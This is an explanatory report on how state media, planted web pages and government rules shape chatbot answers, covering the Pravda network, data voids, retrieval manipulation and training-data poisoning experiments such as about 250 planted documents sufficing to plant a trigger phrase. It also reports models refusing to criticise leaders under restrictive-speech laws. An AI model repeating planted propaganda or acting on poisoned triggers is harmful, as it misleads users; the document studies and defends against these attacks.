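The researchers also ran a smaller test on vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, which suggested that public health agencies influence what models answer in their national languages too. This supports the idea that a dominant institution can shape answers in its own language, but it also means that a difference between a model's answers in two languages is not by itself a sign of propaganda.

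Governments may also influence models through their speech laws. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. The board asked ten models for material criticising political leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries, even though the board ran the tests from Australia. Two models refused none of the requests. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning usually mentioned laws against insulting the monarch or other criminal restrictions. Such a model may be applying what it has learned about a law rather than repeating state media.

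Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each of their six studies could have other explanations, but argue that media control best explains them all. That seems reasonable for China, where they found state media text in a corpus, phrases from it in commercial models, and an effect in an experiment. For the other 37 countries, their only evidence is the final comparison. They also write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past.

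### The same tests on newer models

Hendrix (2026) accepted the paper's conclusions in an early response, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, and told readers to expect chatbots to repeat propaganda. An obvious objection was that companies had retired nearly all the models in the paper by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore repeated three tests on models from 2026, covering memorisation, differences between Chinese and English answers, and press freedom.

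Messing, one of the researchers, reports a strong negative correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and how much more favourable the models were in the national language. The correlation covers 38 countries, the original 37 plus China.

All nine models in the *Model Audit*, the new comparison of Chinese and English, were more favourable to China in Chinese. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable one only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan. Comparing a model's answers across languages can therefore miss a slant that appears in all of them.

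The *Cross-Model Audit* compared different models' answers in the same language and gave each model a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest in both languages. Its score implies that it would give the more favourable answer in roughly 98% of comparisons with an average model, or odds of about 40 to 1. DeepSeek is Chinese and must follow Chinese rules, so its training text may explain only part of this result.

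The new tests differ from the originals in ways that affect the results. For *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers looked for the missing ending anywhere in a model's reply instead of only at the start, which can only raise the count. They rescored the older models the same way, but they let the newer ones write replies up to four times as long and told them to continue the text directly. These changes may explain some of the large rise in memorisation that Messing reports. They affect the comparison between state and ordinary phrases much less, and the newer models still completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

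The *Cross-National Audit* also dropped questions that a model refused in either language, whereas the original study had sent refusals to the judges like any other answer. This removed 33.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions but only 2.5% of GPT-5.5's. If a model refuses mostly on the most sensitive subjects, the results provide little evidence about those subjects. Several of the tested models also served as judges.

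Other tests have looked at false claims rather than favourable answers. Linkiesta's *Quando i chatbot parlano cinese, la propaganda passa più facilmente* (2026) reports that chatbots tested by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, repeated pro-Beijing falsehoods in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a more encouraging test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Language also affects how often chatbots repeat falsehoods, but less than the gaps in favourability might suggest.

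### How much web text comes from state media?

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) gives a wider view of what models may be learning from. The researchers extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2. They took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database of government-linked media, and included every outlet whose website they could find. They used the database's ratings to divide the outlets into independent ones, such as the BBC, and controlled ones, such as Russia's RT.

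State media supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. The table shows this share for several languages. The last column is the share multiplied by the proportion of those pages that came from controlled outlets.

| Language | Share of pages from all state media | Share of pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
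| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |

A high share of state media pages can mean different things. Norwegian Nynorsk's state media pages come from independent broadcasters, while nearly all of Serbian's come from controlled outlets. "Controlled" does not always mean authoritarian. Since 2025, the database has also classified the agency that runs Voice of America, an American government broadcaster, as controlled.

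Li and colleagues found that state media's own sites accounted for only 0.2% of pages in Chinese. Waight and colleagues' figure was higher, at 1.64%, but they counted official wording anywhere on the web. The shares in the table may therefore understate how far state media's wording has spread in other languages too.

In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Multiplying these figures shows that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all pages, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. Controlled outlets did publish much more from 2016, but the sharp change in 2024 came mainly from independent publishers blocking crawlers.

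Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, so some outlets may be mislabeled in earlier crawls. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rose from 33% to 82%.

A few active outlets can dominate a subject even if they supply little of the whole corpus. In controlled media, Li and colleagues found 215,984 distinct English-language articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. On most topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied between 95% and 99% of the factual statements. One Russian article described the peninsula as having "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one described it as annexed by Russia. A model also learns about Crimea from private newspapers and Wikipedia, which these counts leave out.

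State media can also influence answers through retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four models who owns 251 disputed territories and gave them relevant state media articles. When a model received only articles from the country associated with the question's language, its answers shifted towards that country's claims, and the shift was largest when the articles were in English. Mixing articles from all the rival countries made the answers more consistent across languages.

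In one study, state media made answers less factual in 8 of 16 set-ups and more factual in 2. The study used Wikipedia as its ground truth for who owns each territory, so "less factual" means further from Wikipedia's version. Giving the models Wikipedia articles improved their scores in 7 of 8 set-ups, as one would expect. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh conflicting articles better.

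### One developer's filter for Russian propaganda

The Latvian company Tilde tried to keep state propaganda out of a model's training text. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe the model, which was built for 34 European languages and trained on 2 trillion tokens from sources including CulturaX and FineWeb-2. They filtered the text in two stages and give different reasons for each.

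Bergmanis and colleagues began by removing whole websites in every language. The list included Russian state outlets that the European Union has sanctioned since March 2022, sites restricted by national regulators such as Latvia's media council, and a network of sites apparently built to reach chatbots rather than readers. They describe complying with these restrictions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

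That is their own reading of the law. They cite EU rules that prohibit broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and a court judgment that upheld the ban, but no decision that applies it to training a model. They also used public and custom lists of disinformation sites, which go beyond the sanctions, so even at this stage some of the filtering was their own decision.

The next stage relied entirely on their own judgement. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 groups with an algorithm that finds words that tend to occur together. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

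They argue that Russian law makes text about the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights one-sided. Publicly opposing the war can bring up to 15 years in prison, and the state also restricts what people can publish about LGBT rights. A model trained on the text that remains legal could present the views left after censorship as public opinion.

A filter that groups documents by vocabulary could delete both an exiled newspaper's report on a massacre and a state broadcaster's denial of it, because the two use many of the same words. The model would then have to answer Russian-language questions about the war largely from what it had learned in other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances, for example from forums where Russians discuss public affairs.

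Tilde filtered only Russian by topic, arguing that people writing in the corpus's other languages can express a range of views on these subjects. Li and colleagues' figures raise doubts about treating all those languages alike. Tilde's model also learned from Serbian, Hungarian and Turkish text, and state media in Serbia, Hungary and Turkey are almost entirely under government control. Tilde had too little Serbian text, so it repeated what it had about 2.2 times on average, which would also have repeated any state media that the website lists had missed. These countries also have independent media, so the problem may be much smaller than in Russian.

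Nobody knows whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test the model for political bias, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. They say most bias tests exist only in English and reflect American culture, and none cover Latvian or Lithuanian. They also could not afford to train a second model without the filter. A cheaper check would be to ask the finished model the same political questions in Russian and Latvian, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese and English. However, this could not separate the filter's effect from other differences between the two languages.

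## Can outsiders plant false claims in a model's answers?

Anyone can publish a false web page, whereas only a government can control a country's press. A false page can reach a chatbot's users in two ways. A developer may include it in a training corpus, and the model may then repeat its claim months or years later. Or the chatbot may find the page in a web search when someone asks a question, even if the page was published that morning.

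It is hard to tell from an answer alone which of these routes a false claim took. If the answer links to the false page, a search probably found it, though the model may also have learned the claim in training. If there is no link, the claim could have come from training, from a page the chatbot read but did not cite, or from the model's guesswork. Researchers can isolate the effect of training only by controlling what a model learns or by testing it without a web search.

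Timing can sometimes show whether a chatbot got a false claim from its training data or from a web search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Every word was made up. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating the ranking. A day is too short to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model, so the chatbot must have found the page by searching, not in its training data as Schneier's title suggests. Hardly anyone else had written about reporters eating hot dogs, which made the topic a data void.

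### The Pravda network

In February 2024 Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed a group of websites that researchers now call the Pravda network. Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish, in dozens of languages, material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, under names such as NATO.News-Pravda.com.

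The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) drew wide attention to the network's possible effect on AI. The project, an American non-profit, estimated that the sites published about 3.6 million articles a year. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) later counted 5.8 million articles in total on 87 sites. The network is still active. In February 2026, more than twenty of its sites carried an unsupported story about a desperate phone call from Ukraine's president to Belgium's prime minister, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

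Very few people read these sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the articles were meant for language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". A month earlier, John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, had told a meeting there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But copying articles automatically takes little effort, so the network could also be an ordinary propaganda effort that failed to find readers.

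CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* counted more than 1,900 links to the Pravda network in 44 language versions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. Developers trust Wikipedia and train models on it, and chatbots search it, so a false claim that an editor takes from one of the network's sites could reach a model's answers through training or search.

### A third of answers or one in twenty?

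NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, the figure that made the network famous, while 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported the false claim.

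| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded in three ways | 13 neutral questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams worded their questions. NewsGuard presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. So two thirds of its prompts pushed towards the false answer, such as "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available there. Alyukov and colleagues borrowed this claim but asked whether he had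 banned it, and they required a yes or no answer.

The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. But five of Alyukov and colleagues' 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been out for more than a month, so the companies had had time to correct those answers. Huo describes Google and Microsoft making similar changes after a later test.

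Neither result shows that the false claims came from the Pravda network. About 151 of the answers NewsGuard collected repeated a false claim, but only 56 of all the answers linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 repeated a claim without such a link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which accounts for some of these. In the other study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and it never linked to the network. It may have used other sites, repeated something from its training or guessed wrong.

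Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links they did find to data voids. Three of their questions concerned famous claims that many news outlets have debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the answers to those questions linked to the network. All 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or to questions about obscure details, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions.

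That prediction seems too strong. On a well-covered subject, a search finds plenty of better pages, and in training, the common version of a claim outweighs a rare one. Planted pages should therefore work mainly in data voids, whether or not anyone aimed them there. A data void can explain why a chatbot would use such a page without explaining why someone published it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could target data voids deliberately, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject instead of concentrating on obscure ones.

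### Russian sources in answers about elections

Chatbots seem to use Russia's official media far more than they use the Pravda network. ISD asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five western European languages, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Questions biased in Russia's favour led to more of these citations.

A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), followed in November 2026. Written for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, it examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October. The researchers put 54 questions in three languages to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews over ten weeks. The table shows how many answers cited at least one source linked to a hostile state. The figures for sources such a state owns outright come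 from *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (Propastop, 2026), an Estonian blog's account of the study.

| Language of the question | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Cited a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The higher figures depend on the researchers' judgment of who is under Russian influence. The assistants most often cited bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet operating in Latvia, which the researchers considered to follow Kremlin narratives. But even the narrower count is more than twelve times as high in Russian as in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations.

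An answer that cites a hostile source can still be true, and the answers were mostly accurate where the researchers could check the facts. Claude, for instance, cited Russia's election commission for a description of how Latvia's electoral system works. But readers seldom learn what they are relying on. Of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media, 5.4% identified them as such.

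Citations of hostile sources did not increase before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants pick sources, not to a coordinated campaign. This is weak evidence on its own, since a year-round campaign would not cause an increase before the election either. Claude also almost stopped using two Russian state outlets shortly before the election, which could have hidden an increase.

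Differences between the assistants are better evidence that companies' choices matter. In Russian, the share of answers citing hostile sources was 57.5% for Google's Gemini, 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google's AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI's search. All four were asked the same questions and had the same web to search, yet the rates differed widely even between Google's two products.

These results fit the data-void explanation less well. Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, such as history and minority rights. As many as 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers cited them. But a subject may have plenty of reliable pages in Latvian and English and few in Russian. Results for Sweden's election are consistent with this and show that the problem does not affect every minority language. Hostile sources were cited in 20.9% of Russian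 answers, compared with 0.1% of Swedish ones and less than 1% of Arabic and Somali ones.

### Questions chosen to find data voids

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately looked for data voids by picking claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. Researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them, and analysed 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims.

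Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. But Claude questioned or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in only 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in 34%.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI, it had not, so no mainstream outlet had reported on it. Mistral once answered simply that Russia had taken the village. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. When the researchers asked Mistral this question eight times, its replies ranged from stating the capture as fact to saying there was no evidence for it. A test that asks each question once can therefore make a chatbot look much better or worse than it usually is.

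GDI chose subjects because they had so little reliable coverage, so the 70% figure shows what chatbots do when nearly every page on a subject repeats the same falsehood, not how often users receive one. In the same test, Claude searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so the researchers had to read the text of its answers to work out which sources it had used. Studies that count only links, including the Latvian one, may therefore miss some retrieved pages.

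*GEO for Geopolitics*, a study by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, tested five models with questions based on material from one suspect source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created the foundation, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Euronews (2026) reports that in one case a small Mistral model supported a story linking Ukrainian officials to cryptocurrency mining and cited the foundation's supposed investigation.

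In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) reports that 16.6% of the 3,000 answers served the foundation's aim, and another 30.9% used its claims without warning readers about the source. Most of the rest rebutted the claims directly. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), relaying a report in The Observer, puts that group at 52%. The answers contained 437 different links to the foundation's material across a group of connected sites. A chatbot that finds the same story on several of these sites may treat them as separate sources.

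Miller says this manipulates retrieval rather than training, and he considers it deliberate. Part of the evidence is that 98% of the pages his team audited let AI crawlers copy text without limit. This is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that few misinformation sites ask AI crawlers to stay away. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* makes a related criticism, that the researchers showed leading questions about invented stories can draw bad answers but did not show that Russia built the websites for that purpose.

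### Plans to reach chatbots

Leaked documents provide better evidence of intent. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), written for Bloomberg, reviews 73 files from the Social Design Agency. The agency is a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation.

One proposal was for a copy of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia, which had an election in June 2026. Staff would watch which pages attracted the most readers and add material favourable to Russia. A planning document for Germany mentions 200,000 web pages and sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles and "training" six AI platforms. It does not name the websites. "Training" may just mean publishing pages in the hope that chatbots will find them.

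Most of the files carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that they believed the files were genuine. Baker and Bengani also used old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian address. Separately, they found three Wikipedia-style sites aimed at Armenia. One had copied an article on the Armenian diaspora and removed its references to the end of the Soviet Union. The hosting provider suspended the three sites two days after the election.

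The files do not show that any chatbot changed its answers. A contractor that reports to officials also has reason to exaggerate, as Alyukov and colleagues note about Kremlin campaigns in general. A lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last without a large group of editors to update them. Updates matter less for a site meant to influence chatbots, because a few altered pages on obscure subjects might be enough.

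Israel's government, like Russia's, has been involved. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* recounts a Guardian investigation of a website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm had created the site, and the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The Guardian said the aim was to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Here too, the evidence concerns the plan and doesn't show whether it worked.

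### How much planted text would change a model?

None of these studies can show whether planted pages changed a commercial model during training. Outsiders cannot search most companies' training data, and they cannot retrain the model without the suspect pages. Researchers have instead planted text in training data they control.

In one experiment, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of medical training tokens with misinformation. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), which cites the experiment, reports that the models then gave measurably harmful answers, but standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. In a corpus of 10 billion medical tokens, 0.001% would be 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

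Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that the effect of planted documents may depend on their number rather than their share of the corpus. About 250 were enough to affect every model the researchers tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had learned from over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

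However, the experiment tested whether a model would produce gibberish after a particular phrase, not whether it would repeat a false claim. Hardly any other text showed what should follow that phrase, so the planted documents had little competition. A false date for a famous battle would have to compete with thousands of pages that give the right one. The result probably applies best to subjects that few pages cover, and it is unclear how well it applies even to those.

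*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a study from July 2026, made the test more realistic by including the filters that a page has to pass before it enters a corpus. In the study, many of the planted pages passed the filters, and models trained on the planted text showed its effect at every size tested. The paper also cites earlier work in which behaviour planted during pretraining survived later safety training.

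By these measures, the Pravda network publishes enough to plausibly affect a model's training, though no public evidence shows that it has. If each article averages 500 tokens, 3.6 million articles come to 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Developers would delete many of the articles as copies, and crawlers will have missed others, but a tiny fraction of the 3.6 million would still be more than 250 documents.

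Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without a web search, so tests of these models can at least detect the effects of training. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared several such models on Russian disinformation. When asked in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian resisted the disinformation least, and one adapted for Russian rejected it most firmly. A model's resistance therefore does not simply follow the country or language its developers had in mind. This kind of comparison cannot separate the effects of planted pages from those of everything else the models learned.

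### Blocking known sites

An exclusion list is a list of websites that a company refuses to use. A developer can remove these sites from a model's training text, and a chatbot company can remove them from search results. Bergmanis and colleagues, for example, excluded the Pravda network from the training text for Tilde's model.

The people who maintain the list decide which sites are unacceptable. Some lists come from governments, such as the EU's sanctions and a French government database of sites linked to Russia. Others come from think tanks and companies such as CheckFirst and Recorded Future. Huo explains that NPR identified state media in its test of chatbots by matching the cited links against five databases.

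It is easy to agree on blocking a network of anonymous sites that copy Russian state media, but much harder to agree on blocking bb.lv, which operates openly in Latvia. Blocking can also remove useful evidence. For example, a statement from Russia's defence ministry is the best source for what the ministry claims, even if the claim is false. GDI therefore sees no problem with a chatbot citing such a page, as long as it names the source and gives the reader the context.

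Lists also go out of date. NewsGuard warns that the Pravda network keeps adding new addresses, and that blocking all of them would still leave the state media and influencers it copies from. GDI's experiment suggests that this limitation is real. With an exclusion list of 191 sites, those sites appeared in Claude's search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30 without the list. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13 out of 34. Other sites may have carried the same claims. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

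### Filling data voids

Alyukov and colleagues propose that search companies work with reputable news organisations to cover neglected subjects in advance, because blocking a bad page does not give the chatbot a better source. They also suggest that search engines warn users and chatbots when a query has few reliable results.

There is some evidence that reliable pages help in both training and retrieval. Huo reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found more inaccurate answers on subjects with many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers when its training data includes them. A single reliable page can be enough for retrieval. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about cases in which the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in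 Turkish, and a chatbot found it and summarised it for him.

Programs can copy false claims faster than fact-checkers can write corrections. The Pravda network publishes about 10,000 articles a day, while a fact-checker may need hours to establish that a remote village has not been captured. Fact-checkers do not have to answer every copy, but they do have to learn that a false claim exists, and by then some users may already have asked a model about it.

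A reliable page also helps only if chatbots can read it and select it as a source. Many of the news organisations best placed to fill a data void block AI crawlers. Claude cited Russia's election commission on how Latvians vote, even though Latvian official sources offered the same information. According to Propastop, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend that public authorities publish reliable information in several languages and that AI companies explain how they choose their sources.

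## Can a law or an owner decide what a model treats as true?

Planting pages is an indirect way to change a model's answers. Governments can also write rules for AI companies, and a company's owner can order staff to change the model itself. China, the United States and the European Union all have rules on training text or truthfulness, but the rules differ greatly in who decides disputed facts.

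### China's limits on training text

A Chinese national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the standard. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it because one of its purposes is to support the registration of services that can influence public opinion.

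The standard sets these pass marks:

| What the company or an assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Not specified | No more than 5% of content in violation |
| Training text, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of violations |
| Training text, checked by programs | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of violations |
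| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of violations |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

An appendix lists 31 kinds of violation. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as discrimination, defamation and breaches of copyright or privacy. Another is "false and harmful information", so a page that gives the wrong year for a bridge would probably pass because the error is harmless. An accurate report about a mining disaster might be rejected, because the item on harming the national image has no exception for true statements.

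A "source" can be a whole website. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles count as violations, a company is not allowed to train on any of its articles, including the other 94%. The limits on the corpus as a whole are looser than they look, because a corpus of ten billion pages could contain nearly 400 million violations and still be more likely than not to pass the human check.

The rules set no minimum score for accuracy. Companies must take technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but assessors check only whether those measures exist, not whether the answers are right. Under the rules for labelled training examples, a company has a batch relabelled if a spot check finds inaccurate labels, but must discard the batch if the check finds illegal or "unhealthy" content.

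A company can't avoid trouble by making its model refuse every political question, because the model should answer some questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. To answer them without harming the national image, the model almost has to give an acceptable version. This may help explain why DeepSeek's model described China's political system with an official slogan, even in English.

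Chinese companies write their own criteria for recognising each violation, and their staff apply them first. Regulators and outside assessors can then run the same tests, so the state makes the final decision on politically sensitive facts. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter measures while the companies compete so fiercely.

### "Truth-seeking" in American government contracts

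The American rules apply only to models that federal agencies buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second forbids the model from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

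That definition of truth-seeking gives no way to decide which information is reliable, though few people would object to it. The order also takes a position on some disputed subjects. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts in DEI, and it describes DEI as displacing the commitment to truth. Researchers disagree about how far unconscious bias affects people's behaviour, which is partly a question of evidence. An official could read a fair summary of that research as either truthful or ideological. Some of the order's other examples are much clearer, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

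Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, gave agencies their instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Vendors show compliance mainly through documents. They must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guidance and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including political bias test results and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The instructions include no list of approved sources or minimum accuracy score, and each agency judges compliance for itself. They expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

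The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned these instructions into a contract clause. Vendors must promise that they used reasonable processes to make answers factual, such as carefully chosen data sources and suitable benchmarks. They must also test for bias, using "prompt pairs" where feasible. A tester might ask a model to assess a Democratic senator and then a Republican one, and compare the tone of the answers. The department can withhold payment or end the contract if it reasonably decides that a vendor has broken the clause and the vendor does not fix the problem in time.

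Prompt pairs measure whether a model treats two sides alike, not whether it is right. If one senator's claim about a vaccine is true and the other's is false, a truthful model has to treat them differently, so it would look less neutral than a model that called both claims "debatable".

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, first tightened its own version and then loosened it. Its June 2026 draft required contractors to "ensure" that models followed both principles. The draft also let the government run unannounced tests using benchmarks that contractors would not see in advance, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). An industry coalition replied that many contractors only operate other companies' models and cannot "guarantee model neutrality",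 according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

The final clause took effect on 19 October. It calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity and drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government can still test a model for truthfulness and for any "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend its use at any time. The clause also overrides a contractor's own policies where they conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A vendor that disagrees with an official about a fact can argue its case, but it may lose the government as a customer in the meantime.

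### What the European summary reveals

The EU requires every company that offers a general-purpose model there to publish a summary of its training content, but this rule doesn't require the content to be accurate. The summary must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A company must give the size of its training data in broad ranges, name the large public datasets it used, and describe its other sources in general terms. It must also list the top 10% of the domains its own crawlers collected from, ranked by how much material each supplied. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

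Someone who wants to know why a model believes a false claim would find several gaps:

- The list of websites covers only what the company crawled itself or had crawled for it. A company that took all its web text from Common Crawl could name Common Crawl and list no websites at all.
- The form does not ask how much text came from each website.
- The questions about data processing cover copyright and illegal content. They explicitly leave out choices made to improve the model's abilities, which would include most quality filters.
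- Pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering do not have to appear.

The gaps make more sense given the form's main purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights without exposing trade secrets. The EU's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office does not check whether a company used particular works, and the form does not require it to judge disputed facts.

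Companies were slow to comply before enforcement began. In an exhaustive search for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The wider review of 80 summaries suggests that publication has since become much more common. Even a complete summary could show only that a model had learned from a certain newspaper, not whether that newspaper's account of an event outweighed the others.

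### Musk's plan to rewrite the training text

An owner can intervene much more directly than any of these rules allow. In June 2025 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, announced on his social network X that the company's chatbot, Grok, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. He complained that any model trained on uncorrected data contained too much garbage, and asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

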